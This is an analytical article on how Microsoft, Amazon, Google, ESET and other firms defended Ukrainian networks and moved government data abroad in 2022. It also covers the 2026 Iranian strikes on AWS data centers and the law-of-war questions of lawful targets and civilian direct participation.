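# Microsoft and other technology companies in Ukraine's 2022 cyber defense, and what it shows about AI companies in war

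## How the companies defended Ukrainian networks

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The day before, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, released a wiper on Ukrainian networks. A wiper is malicious software that destroys the data on a computer. Microsoft employees near Seattle were among the first to notice the attack, and within hours the company was helping Ukraine block it. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller security companies then helped defend Ukrainian networks and move government data to data centers abroad.

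Private firms have long sold weapons to states at war. In Ukraine, technology companies also helped defend the country's networks. Their staff, working mostly from other countries, watched for intrusions, wrote code to block them and, in Microsoft's case, changed settings on government computers.

Besides Microsoft, the companies defending Ukrainian networks included Google, the American security firm Mandiant (which Google bought later in 2022), the network equipment maker Cisco, the Slovak antivirus company ESET and Recorded Future. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, information about attackers, their tools and their targets that is gathered from many networks. According to Zero Day's *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict*, the companies gave some of this help free and government-related bodies paid for some. Recorded Future donated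 software worth about $10 million, which more than nine Ukrainian agencies used. Microsoft valued its own support at $239 million by June 2022, but that includes cloud hosting and aid to businesses, nonprofits and refugees as well as network defense.

Most of these companies already had ties to Ukraine. The government was a Microsoft customer, and its computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, was a client of Recorded Future. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder 2025), an Atlantic Council study that draws on interviews with company executives, found that Mandiant and its competitor CrowdStrike had tracked hackers in Ukraine since at least 2014. A company can only see and protect machines that already run its software, and because of these ties, many Ukrainian machines did in February 2022.

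International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. The companies' staff and equipment start with that protection, but lawyers disagree about how much help the companies can give a state at war before their staff and equipment lose it.

### Microsoft's defense, step by step

The work began before the invasion, in January 2022, when Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center found an earlier wiper, WhisperGate, in more than a dozen Ukrainian networks. The company then set up a secure line to senior Ukrainian cyber officials, as it recounted that April in *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022), and the line was open when the next wiper appeared.

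Microsoft called the new wiper program FoxBlade, while other researchers call it HermeticWiper. The company detected it at 19 government and critical infrastructure organizations, according to its June report, *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive in charge of countering major attacks, told NPR that the wiper struck about 300 systems about ten hours before the missile and tank attacks (Michigan Public, 2022).

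People in the United States could see this through endpoint protection, security software on individual computers that receives updates over the internet and blocks known or suspicious programs. Microsoft's version, Defender, also sends information back to the company. Microsoft receives 24 trillion signals a day from devices and cloud services around the world, and its analysts look for anomalies in them. Once they had a copy of FoxBlade, they wrote signatures for it, which are patterns that Defender can match against files on a computer. Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022), a statement from the first week of the war, reports that it took three hours to go from discovery to signature. Defender then downloaded the signatures on other machines and blocked the program there.

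Three hours was a fast response, but the signature probably came too late for most of the 300 systems. The attackers had prepared FoxBlade separately for each target, and once launched it spread quickly to every computer on an organization's centrally managed network. The signature protected everyone else, and it helped against later attacks, since the hackers used FoxBlade again in at least two of the following weeks. They also altered their malware slightly with each wave, so the analysts had to keep writing new signatures, which they did several times within a few hours.

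Signatures deal with malware that someone has already found. Microsoft also tried to close the routes the hackers used to get in, including email servers with known flaws that nobody had fixed. It had recently bought RiskIQ, whose technology scans an organization's systems from the outside, as an attacker would, and maps those that still have such flaws. Microsoft gave Ukrainian officials the results for government systems free of charge. Ukrainian network staff were responsible for the repairs, with support from CERT-UA.

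The most unusual measure involved a Microsoft Defender setting called controlled folder access, which stops untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders. A wiper has to change files, so the setting can limit the damage even from a program that has no signature yet. The setting is off by default, and an organization's own administrators normally turn it on across their machines, which was slow and sometimes dangerous work in a country under bombardment. In April Microsoft wrote that it had recommended the setting to Ukrainian organizations. By June it was reporting that the Ukrainian government had used "special legal measures" to let the company turn the setting on remotely, on devices throughout the government and across the country. Microsoft did not name the law or say how many devices were involved. This is the clearest case of a foreign company operating the computers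 of a country at war during the conflict, since the other measures amounted to advice or routine product updates.

Microsoft's main example of artificial intelligence in Ukraine's cyber defense was an attack on a shipping company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. In March 2022 the GRU group behind FoxBlade, which Microsoft called Iridium and others call Sandworm, targeted the company with a wiper. One of the company's systems ran Defender with cloud protection turned on. Several machine-learning models combined signals from the company's network and Microsoft's cloud, classified the program as malicious and blocked it the first time it appeared, with no human involved. A signature could not have blocked it, because no analyst had yet examined the program. Microsoft said this level of detection did not work outside cloud services.

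This is a single case reported by the vendor, and the account may be incomplete. In its April report, Microsoft listed a destructive attack by the same group in the same month on the network of a transport and logistics firm based in western Ukraine. If that firm was the Lviv company, blocking the wiper on one system may not have saved the rest of the network.

### The American part in the first warning

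Microsoft warned Ukraine's top cyberdefense authority directly, rather than through US officials, according to *Microsoft enters war after Ukraine hit by malware* (Sanger, Barnes and Conger, 2022), a New York Times report published within a week of the attack. Burt then contacted Anne Neuberger, the senior White House official responsible for cybersecurity. She asked whether Microsoft would share details of the code with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, for fear that the wiper would spread and cripple NATO or hit western European banks. She made the introductions before midnight in Washington.

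The companies did the blocking because they controlled the software. Even if American intelligence agencies had spotted the attack, Sanger and colleagues wrote, they did not have the infrastructure to block it that quickly. Some executives with new security clearances joined secure calls for briefings from the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and British authorities. Microsoft kept the US government informed of what it found. It also advised Ukraine about attacks on military institutions and manufacturers, so its help was not purely civilian.

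### Google and ESET

Google offered Ukrainian websites Project Shield, a free service that absorbs the floods of junk traffic attackers use to try to knock sites offline. Google's threat analysts also tracked attempts to break into the accounts of people in Ukraine. In February 2023, the company published *Fog of War*, a review of the conflict's first year that drew on its own observations and Mandiant's.

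Google's early impression differed from Microsoft's. In the first days of the invasion, Shane Huntley, who directed Google's threat analysis group, told Sanger and colleagues that Russian targeting was "mostly business as normal". That same week, Microsoft counted 22 destructive incidents. Both can be right, because Huntley was talking about attempts to hack accounts, while Microsoft was looking at Windows computers inside ministries and companies. What a company sees of the war depends on which of its products the attackers touch.

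ESET's best-known contribution came in April 2022, when a GRU unit tried to cut the electricity in one region of Ukraine. Bateman (2022) reconstructed the case in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The hackers had been inside the power company's network since February or earlier. On April 8 they deployed Industroyer2, a more sophisticated version of malware the same unit had used to cut power in part of Ukraine in 2016. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said they meant to cut off power to 1.5 to 2 million people. CERT-UA and ESET found and stopped the malware, and Microsoft reported that it had helped. According to an early Ukrainian document, nine substations went down temporarily, but Zhora later called that a mistake and said nobody lost power.

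Of all the successes that companies and officials described, this one had the clearest stakes, because the earlier version had cut off people's power. For comparison, on a single day that November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said 4.5 million Ukrainians were without electricity after Russian strikes on the power system.

### Whether defense proved stronger than attack

Microsoft concluded in June 2022 that Ukraine's cyber defenses had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities". It reported detecting attempts to use eight destructive programs against 48 agencies and enterprises in Ukraine. It had also detected Russian efforts to break into 128 organizations in 42 other countries, and judged 29% of those efforts successful.

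The 29% is the success rate of espionage against Ukraine's supporters, though CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft's Ukraine report* described it as the success rate of attacks on Ukraine. Microsoft thought its figures probably understated Russian success, because most of the victims ran their own servers, where the company sees less.

The claim about defense mainly concerns destructive attacks inside Ukraine, for which Microsoft gave no success rate. Its April data make the claim look doubtful. Between February 23 and April 8, Microsoft counted 37 destructive incidents, roughly one per organization, and said that such attacks had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems. That is a large number of successful attacks compared with the 48 organizations targeted by late June, although the two counts do not match exactly because an organization hit twice may appear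 twice in the first. The claim looks stronger if one counts computers. The hackers typically broke into hundreds of machines and then tried to spread their malware to thousands more, so the defenses may have contained attacks that they failed to prevent. Microsoft did not publish the numbers needed to check this.

Microsoft had also been more careful in April, when it wrote that it could not evaluate the broader strategic impact of the attacks. In June it wrote that they had failed strategically. It had also called it "unclear" in April whether Russian hackers and troops were coordinating or just pursuing the same priorities, but by June it was writing that the Russian military had "combined cyber and conventional weapons" in its assault on a nuclear power plant. The evidence was the same both times. On March 2 Microsoft saw a Russian group moving through the nuclear power company's network,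 and the next day Russian troops occupied that company's largest plant.

That passage drew most of the criticism when CyberScoop spoke to a dozen security analysts, executives, military practitioners and scholars. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that moving through a company's network is not a weapon, and that the network was the company's rather than the plant's. Bateman made a similar objection. Another of Microsoft's examples was an intrusion into a government network in Vinnytsia two days before missiles hit the city's airport. Neither intrusion seems to have disabled anything, so at most they were spying. Microsoft's April report also included a map showing that regions with heavy fighting tended to have heavy hacking. It measured hacking by the activity that Defender had detected and blocked. A region with a big city will have more computers running Defender and more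 buildings worth bombing, so the map could show this pattern even if nobody coordinated the hacking with the fighting.

Several of the experts saw the report as a sales pitch. Microsoft credited the outcome to two things it sells, the public cloud (computing and storage rented from a company whose data centers serve many customers) and endpoint protection. One of the sharpest critics, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, worked for a competitor, SentinelOne. Rid, who did not work for a competitor, praised Microsoft's threat analysts but faulted the report. Microsoft replied that it had written for a broad audience and stood by its findings. Its account was in one respect less flattering to the defense than that of the head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, who said in July that no attack in four months had destroyed any database.

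Bateman did the most thorough outside check of Microsoft's data on destructive attacks, comparing it with two other datasets. The three datasets count different things but show the same overall pattern.

| Source of data | What it counted | First week of the war | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Organizations attacked | 22 | About three a week for five weeks, then about one a week until late June; almost none in August and September |
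| Mandiant | Attacks | 5 | Fewer than one a week through October |
| CyberPeace Institute | Publicly reported attacks affecting civilians | Part of a large cluster over the first few weeks | None from April through October |

The collections are not wholly independent, since Microsoft is one of the CyberPeace Institute's supporters, but the decline in attacks is hard to dispute. Successful defense alone does not easily explain it, because one would expect hackers whose attacks were failing to keep trying. Bateman argues that Russia's cyber forces were too small for a war of this size and slow to replace the tools and access they had used up. The companies may have made those tools run out faster by exposing each new program, though nobody has measured by how much.

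Bateman still counted the "exceptional defensive efforts by Ukraine and its partners" among the most important reasons for Russia's poor results, along with Russia's lack of cyber capacity and the weakness of its other institutions. He reviewed 25 proposed explanations and concluded that several of these factors could have been different without changing the outcome much. It is hard to separate the companies' contribution from the other factors, especially because US government teams also worked on Ukrainian networks before and after the invasion.

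Endpoint protection on office computers could not have prevented the attack that may have mattered most. An hour before the invasion, GRU hackers got into the management network of Viasat, an American satellite internet provider, and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, several thousand of them in Ukraine. Zhora first spoke of a huge loss of communications, then said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup. Bateman thought it plausible that the hack hurt Ukrainian forces around Kyiv, where Russian jamming had already cut many of their links.

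Some officials think outsiders have underrated the attacks. Two NATO intelligence officials argued in April 2022 that cyber operations were Russia's biggest military success of the war up to then. In November 2023, the American research organization CNA (2023) found that experts still had no clear consensus on how to read the evidence. The record supports a narrower claim than Microsoft's. Company staff and Ukrainian defenders stopped some dangerous attacks, and the rest did little damage by the standards of this war. Nobody has shown how much worse the damage would have been without the companies.

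### Help after the first months

Schroeder reported in November 2025 that dozens of company representatives had struggled to learn whether their help worked once they had delivered it. The early rush was part of the problem. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, said that he sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organizations in the first month. Ukrainian offices, facing immediate threats, often sent the same request to several companies in the hope that one would answer, and some companies spent time on help that nobody used. A nonprofit group, the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, formed to coordinate the offers, and in 2024 it published a method for judging the effect of the assistance. Some large companies kept dealing with Kyiv directly because they thought it was faster.

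Money became the larger problem. Much of the help began without payment, and many companies had no formal contract for it, according to participants in a Georgetown University workshop summarized in *Volunteer Force* (Fox and Probasco, 2023). The work let the companies see Russian methods up close and use what they learned to protect paying customers elsewhere. One threat intelligence executive, in an interview with Schroeder, called that access "a gold mine." But executives in the United States and Europe told her that they wanted to continue but could not support Ukraine indefinitely without government funding. They rated Britain's foreign ministry a very effective channel for such aid. One of them thought the US government had concentrated on weapons and humanitarian relief and given digital help much less attention.

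## Moving government data abroad, and when a data center may be attacked

Security software cannot protect a server from a missile. Microsoft wrote in June 2022 that a week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, because a data protection law barred public bodies from storing or processing data in the public cloud. Some private companies also had to keep certain data in the country. On February 17, 2022, parliament amended the law to allow public bodies and these companies to copy their records to data centers abroad.

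### How the data left Ukraine

On February 24, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador at the embassy in London. They listed the most essential records with pen and paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. The list included the population register, the anti-corruption databases, and records of land ownership, taxes, banking and education.

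Amazon then sent in Snowballs, rugged storage devices the size of a suitcase, so officials could copy data onto them from government servers. The technology news site The Stack reported that three left Dublin for Poland. They reached Kraków on Saturday morning and their destinations in Ukraine by early Sunday, according to Amazon.

At the same time, Microsoft was working with more than 90 digital officers across the Ukrainian government, and within ten weeks they had moved many of the central government's most important operations to data centers across Europe. By June 2022 Microsoft had committed $107 million in free services to this work, which had reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises.

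In December 2022 the Los Angeles Times reported that Amazon's work in Ukraine covered 27 ministries, 18 universities and 10 million gigabytes (10 petabytes) of data. Amazon's own page, updated in April 2023, listed 42 government authorities and 24 universities but still "over 10 petabytes". Either the organizations added since December had little data or Amazon had not updated the total. One bank, PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukrainians, moved 4 petabytes. If the total includes the bank, as the newspaper's list suggests, the government and everyone else supplied only about 6 petabytes. Amazon also valued its support for Ukraine at more than $75 million, but that figure can't be compared with Microsoft's $107 million because it includes blankets, food and medical supplies as well as cloud services.

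The Snowballs drew most of the publicity, but three of them could have carried only a small part of the data. The Los Angeles Times identified the model as the Snowball Edge and said it holds up to 80 terabytes. Three full devices would hold 240 terabytes, or 2.4% of the 10 petabytes. Moving all the data three devices at a time would have taken about 42 trips, or 16 with the 210-terabyte version that AWS lists in its current documentation.

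Most of the data must therefore have left over the internet, on repeated trips, or on devices Amazon has not mentioned. The newspaper reported that much of it went over secure networks. This is plausible, because PrivatBank finished in less than 45 days, and sending 4 petabytes in that time takes a steady 8 gigabits per second, which a commercial fiber link can carry. Amazon has not given a breakdown. When The Stack asked Maxwell whether the devices had come back out of Ukraine, he declined to discuss the logistics, citing security.

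### What the move achieved and what it cost

An early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a government data center, according to Microsoft, yet the government kept operating. Microsoft partly credits the move to the cloud for how little missiles and wiper malware affected the government's work. That is plausible for the war as a whole, but the strike is weak evidence for it because Microsoft did not say when it happened or what the center held. If it came in the first days, most of the migration had not yet happened, and something else, such as a second copy inside Ukraine, must have kept services running.

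Most of the examples of how moving data abroad helped come from Amazon. PrivatBank's customers could still reach their money. Students who had fled could prove their degrees to employers and universities. A copy of the land registry abroad gives owners evidence if an occupier hands their homes to someone else, although it does not get them their homes back. Data centers abroad kept their power when Russia struck the Ukrainian grid, but people in a blackout could not always connect to them. Fedorov called the blackouts the country's biggest challenge in late 2022.

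In return, Ukraine came to depend on foreign companies that can raise prices, change terms or leave. Executives warned Schroeder that free service could also end. Moving back would be hard too. PrivatBank's head of IT said the bank intended to stay in the cloud after the war, and Amazon has been training Ukrainians to use its products. Companies do sometimes withdraw service. In 2025 Microsoft cut an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its cloud, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security.

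Another risk is that military use can turn a commercial data center into a lawful target. Microsoft wrote that the cloud had sustained Ukraine's "civil and military operations". Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, also runs on the public cloud, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute.

### When the law allows an attack

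The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It also binds countries that never joined the treaty, including the United States, Israel and Iran, because it has become customary law. An object has to meet two conditions:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

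Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may target it. For a data center, "use" means what it does now and "purpose" means what a military intends to do with it. Just Security explains that a contract between an army and a cloud company is not enough to make a data center a lawful target, because the particular building has to serve the military.

An attack on a data center that holds only Ukraine's land records would be unlawful. The records matter a great deal to homeowners and the state, but they contribute nothing to military action. According to Just Security, it would also be unlawful to attack a center that stores only the personnel files of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

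A data center that holds only military intelligence clearly meets the first condition. It will usually meet the second too, since destroying it disrupts the enemy's access to the data. Just Security argues that this holds even when the enemy has backups, though the advantage is then smaller. That seems too permissive, because if a complete copy is running in another building, the attack may achieve little beyond destroying hardware.

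If the data center holds both civilian and military data, it is a dual-use object. The law has no intermediate status for such objects, and on the prevailing view, the military use makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The rule of proportionality also prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

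There are two main views on whether damage to the civilian parts of a mixed data center counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as entirely military, so damage to the servers with the land records does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes and interprets the law of war, says the attacker must count that damage and try to avoid it, for example by hacking the military servers instead of bombing the building. The table applies both views to the mixed data center.

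| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the building | Does not count | Counts |
| Loss of the land records themselves | Does not count | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" |
| Injury to civilian staff, damage to nearby homes | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths because a hospital loses its systems, if foreseeable | Counts | Counts |
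| Trouble reaching a bank account | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm |

Whether data counts as an object matters much less if Ukraine keeps another copy of the land records abroad, because the main loss from an attack would then be the cost of some servers. If the only copy is in the building, the lawfulness of an attack could depend heavily on that question, which is unsettled.

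Moffet and Travers, two legal scholars at Queen's University Belfast, take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that bombing a shared data center risks being indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, even if a military uses it, because bombs cannot hit only the military's servers. They rely on a passage in the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, but that passage is about attackers who had a more precise cyber weapon available. An attacker without one could answer that it aimed at a military objective and that proportionality is the right test.

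### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against targets across the Gulf. Drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. RUSI described the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

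The attacks on AWS data centers in the UAE most likely began on March 1, and the Bahrain site most likely failed on March 2. Accounts of the strikes give dates from March 1 to March 3, largely because they describe different moments. On March 1, AWS reported on its status page that "objects" had struck a UAE data center and started a fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. RUSI dates the Bahrain damage to the same morning, but AWS said that its zone there went offline on Monday, March 2, according to The Stack. Late on March 2 in the United States, when it was already March 3 in London, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible.

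AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones within 100 kilometers of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. In the UAE, two zones failed together, and customers could not reliably store or retrieve data. Banks, payment services and delivery apps went down. At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

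Tom's Hardware reported that Iran later hit the sites again. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). By then, most customers had recovered in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

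Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. According to Just Security, Iranian state television said that they had attacked the data centers to find out how these supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers who advise companies on such risks, reports that Iran also argued that the US military had used the data centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. On March 5, US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. Iranian news agencies later published a list of dozens of facilities in the region as suitable targets, including some belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

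No public evidence shows that any military used the three data centers. The US military does buy cloud services from Amazon, and armed forces have a reason to keep computing near the fighting, since distance adds delay. But US rules require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes otherwise. RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites. It suggested other motives for attacking them, including scaring investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life.

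If no military used the centers or planned to, the strikes were unlawful. If Iran was unsure, the prevailing view is that it had to treat them as civilian. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking, so they cannot bomb a building to find out what it does. The state television statement therefore weakens Iran's case. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes, but Just Security says a definitive judgment is impossible without knowing how militaries used the centers and what Iran knew. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful. That could change if Iran had proof of military use before it attacked, but the strikes would still have to meet the rules on proportionality and precautions.

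### Where to keep the data now

In 2022 Microsoft wrote that the key to digital resilience in wartime was being able to move data quickly out of the country. Maxwell made a stronger claim to the Los Angeles Times, saying "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile," but Iran has put one cloud region out of action with drones.

For the most part, though, the Gulf strikes support Microsoft's advice. Customers with copies in other regions recovered, while data held only in Bahrain was lost. On March 2, 2026, the software company Red Hat told affected customers to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe" (*AWS Outage*, 2026). But the strikes do change how governments should choose a location. Moving data abroad does not in itself make it safe, since a foreign government that had used Bahrain as its refuge would have lost its data there. Using several zones in one region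 is not enough either. A government needs copies in more than one country, at least one of them far from any likely war. It also needs them before the first attack, and Ukraine changed its law only a week before Russia invaded.

The target list means that data stored far from a war may still be at risk. RUSI asks whether American companies' data centers are still a good refuge once a country at war treats those companies as enemies. Ukraine's data had additional protection in European data centers, because a Russian missile strike on one in a NATO country would have been an attack on that country.

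Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military and civilian data apart. The law requires them to take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Just Security describes three ways to do this. A military can use its own data centers, as South Korea does. It can rent from a commercial company but keep its data in separate buildings or in self-contained modules, which Amazon makes for the US Defense Department. If it has to share a building, it can avoid those that support hospitals or banks. Moffet and Travers want physical separation everywhere and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area.

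The South Korean and American examples show that classified data and battlefield systems can be kept separate from civilian ones, though this costs money and may mean less capable technology. Israel has argued that its own data centers cannot match what the large cloud companies offer. Separation is much harder when a military buys the same commercial services as everyone else. Hickey and colleagues write that many companies may not be able to separate military and civilian work at present. Those companies often divide customers by software controls alone, so military and civilian data sit on the same machines and one bomb would destroy both.

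Separation also protects civilians only if the attacker knows about it. Cloud companies do not publish which customers' data sits in which building, and Maxwell would not say where the Snowballs went. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize that their facilities are civilian. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations as protected, but it may not help with shared commercial data centers. A government could announce that a building holds only land records, but an enemy willing to break the law would then know where to find them.

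## Whether company staff take part in the war, and whether their state stays neutral

Company employees are civilians, so an army may not attack them. They lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser giving his own views, explained in Just Security that the enemy may then use physical force against them as well as hack their computers. Civilians also have no right to fight, so a state that captures an employee who took part can prosecute them for it.

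Treaties do not define direct participation. In 2009, after six years of consulting experts, the ICRC published its own test in the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance does not bind states, but it is where most of the argument about the companies starts. An act has to meet all three criteria:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity. Failing that, it is likely to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack.
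- Direct causation: the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the act's specific purpose is to support one party to the war by harming another. Observable facts decide this, rather than private motives.

Almost any military harm, violent or not, meets the harm requirement for direct participation in hostilities. Clearing the enemy's mines qualifies, and interfering with a military computer network can too. Causation is much harder to show, because the act must bring about the harm in a single step. Workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection from direct attack because someone else has to fire the ammunition, although the factory itself is a lawful target. The ICRC's experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers were sheltering and told their attackers where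 they were. The experts thought she could be participating directly because the attack relied on her information.

### The test applied to four acts

Microsoft sent signatures to Ukrainian ministries and changed settings on government devices. The other two acts in the table are hypothetical, but they show where the limits are. The guidance is older than the war and does not discuss any of the four acts, so the table's answers are interpretations of its text.

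| Act | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Direct participation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending malware signatures to ministries | Probably, if Russia's military is using the malware | Arguable | No | No |
| Changing settings on government devices remotely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably not |
| Removing a Russian military intruder from an army network | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
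| Giving Ukraine the address of a server it then attacks | Yes, if the attack harms Russia's military | Only if the address is for a particular attack | Only if the company knows the purpose | Yes, if the company knowingly supplies a target |

A signature that blocks a GRU wiper frustrates a Russian military operation, so it may well cause enough harm. But it lacks the belligerent nexus, because Microsoft sent the same signatures to customers around the world, and they would block the wiper no matter who was using it.

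Horowitz gives another reason to protect the staff who write signatures. People do not take part in hostilities by defending themselves or others against unlawful violence, and he applies this to employees who use necessary and proportionate means to protect civilian networks from unlawful attack. The exception covers stopping a wiper aimed at an education ministry, at least if disabling the ministry's computers counts as an attack. It does not cover defending an army's command network, which is a lawful target. An employee may not know which networks the army uses, and the Russians may not know what the employee intended. In case of doubt, the law presumes that a civilian is protected.

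Turning on controlled folder access makes a computer harder to damage later, but doesn't necessarily defeat an attack already under way. In that respect it resembles building and repairing roads and ports, which the ICRC classes as part of the general war effort. Civilians who do such work keep their protection unless it belongs to a specific military operation. Microsoft's measure still came closer to taking part in the war than its signatures did, because Ukraine authorized it specially because of the war, and devices "throughout the government" would seem to include the defense ministry's. If staff turned the setting on across an army network to stop an attack in progress, that would be hard to distinguish from fighting the attack off.

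An employee who removes a GRU hacker from a Ukrainian army network ends a Russian military operation in one step, which benefits Ukraine's army. The ICRC describes defending military objectives against enemy attack as direct participation in hostilities. It was writing about private contractors who guard troops and bases, but the same reasoning applies to networks. The employee could argue that they would remove any intruder for any customer. That is a good argument if they don't know who the intruder is, since people who are unaware of their part in the hostilities keep their protection from attack. It is much weaker if they know they are working for one army against another.

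Passing on a server's address can be participation in the war or an ordinary part of a security company's business. Suppose Ukraine asks a company to locate a server that directs Russian drones, and the company provides the address knowing that Ukraine plans to attack the server. The company's analyst has then supplied targeting information, which is one of the ICRC's examples of participation. But security companies also give all their customers lists of hostile servers to block. If Ukraine picks a target from such a list, the company has not joined the operation. Recorded Future gave Ukraine access to its intelligence portal, and its chief executive told Zero Day that the company's software license allows only defensive use. The license is some evidence of the company's purpose, but weak evidence if staff knew that Ukraine was choosing targets from the portal.

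### Why defensive work can still count

In 2022, two legal scholars gave Zero Day different views on when company staff who help Ukraine are taking part in the war. Michael Schmitt of West Point, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, saw no problem with protecting banks, but thought that defending military networks could make a company's staff targets. He said Russia could use anything that supported Ukraine's "war-sustaining efforts" to justify an attack, but that each act needs its own assessment. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, thought that detecting and removing Russian malware was not direct participation because it does not amount to an attack. He thought that giving Ukraine the location of a Russian system could be direct participation if Ukraine then attacked the system and the damage was more than temporary.

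The guidance supports Schmitt's example but not his general statement. It expressly protects civilians whose work only sustains the war, such as growing food or handling money. For army networks, however, Gill requires more than the guidance. Under the guidance, military harm is enough even without an attack, as with mine clearing.

Pwn All The Things' *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, a reply to Zero Day's article, goes further than Gill by arguing that ordinary defensive work does not cause enough harm to count as direct participation, even on military networks. Its examples are supplying security equipment and endpoint software, and it is right that these are not direct participation. The better reason is causation, since the ICRC treats supplies and services as indirect help. That reasoning does not cover an employee who personally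 fights an intruder on an army's network.

Microsoft told Zero Day that it had taken no part in any offensive cyber action, which would have broken an industry pledge it had signed, and so it saw "no meaningful risk" of blurring the line between civilians and combatants. But the law does not distinguish civilians from combatants by whether their actions are offensive or defensive. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", and an anti-aircraft crew is fighting even if it only shoots at bombers over its own city.

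Microsoft's June 2022 report unintentionally illustrates the same point. It compares the signature distribution system with British radar in 1940, which detected German bombers and directed fighters to them. Civilians who guided fighters to bombers would have been taking a direct part in hostilities. The comparison exaggerates what a signature does, but it shows why calling the work defensive doesn't settle whether company staff are taking a direct part.

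Tom Burt made a better argument, that Microsoft did the same work for Ukraine as for other customers. That is relevant to the belligerent nexus and true of the signatures, but less true of the remote settings, which Microsoft itself called a "wartime innovation".

The same report refers to "Microsoft's direct participation" in Ukraine's defense, but it uses the phrase in its ordinary sense, not as a legal admission. The phrase introduces the scans for unpatched systems and the remote settings, neither of which is likely to meet the ICRC's test for direct participation in hostilities.

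### How long protection is lost, and where

Employees who take a direct part in hostilities regain their protection from attack when they stop. The ICRC counts preparing for an act and traveling to and from it as part of participation, but not the time between acts. Critics call this a revolving door and think it treats such civilians better than soldiers, whom the enemy can attack even while they sleep. Some would let an army attack repeat participants until they stop for good. Horowitz objects that the enemy could then attack an employee at home at night for occasionally helping an army from the office. He also finds it persuasive that someone who starts an automated task regains protection when their own role ends, even if the software keeps running.

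However, if an army gives a contractor a continuous combat role, the ICRC regards the contractor as a member of the armed forces, whom the enemy may attack at any time. An employee who spent every shift fighting off attacks on an army's network might have such a role.

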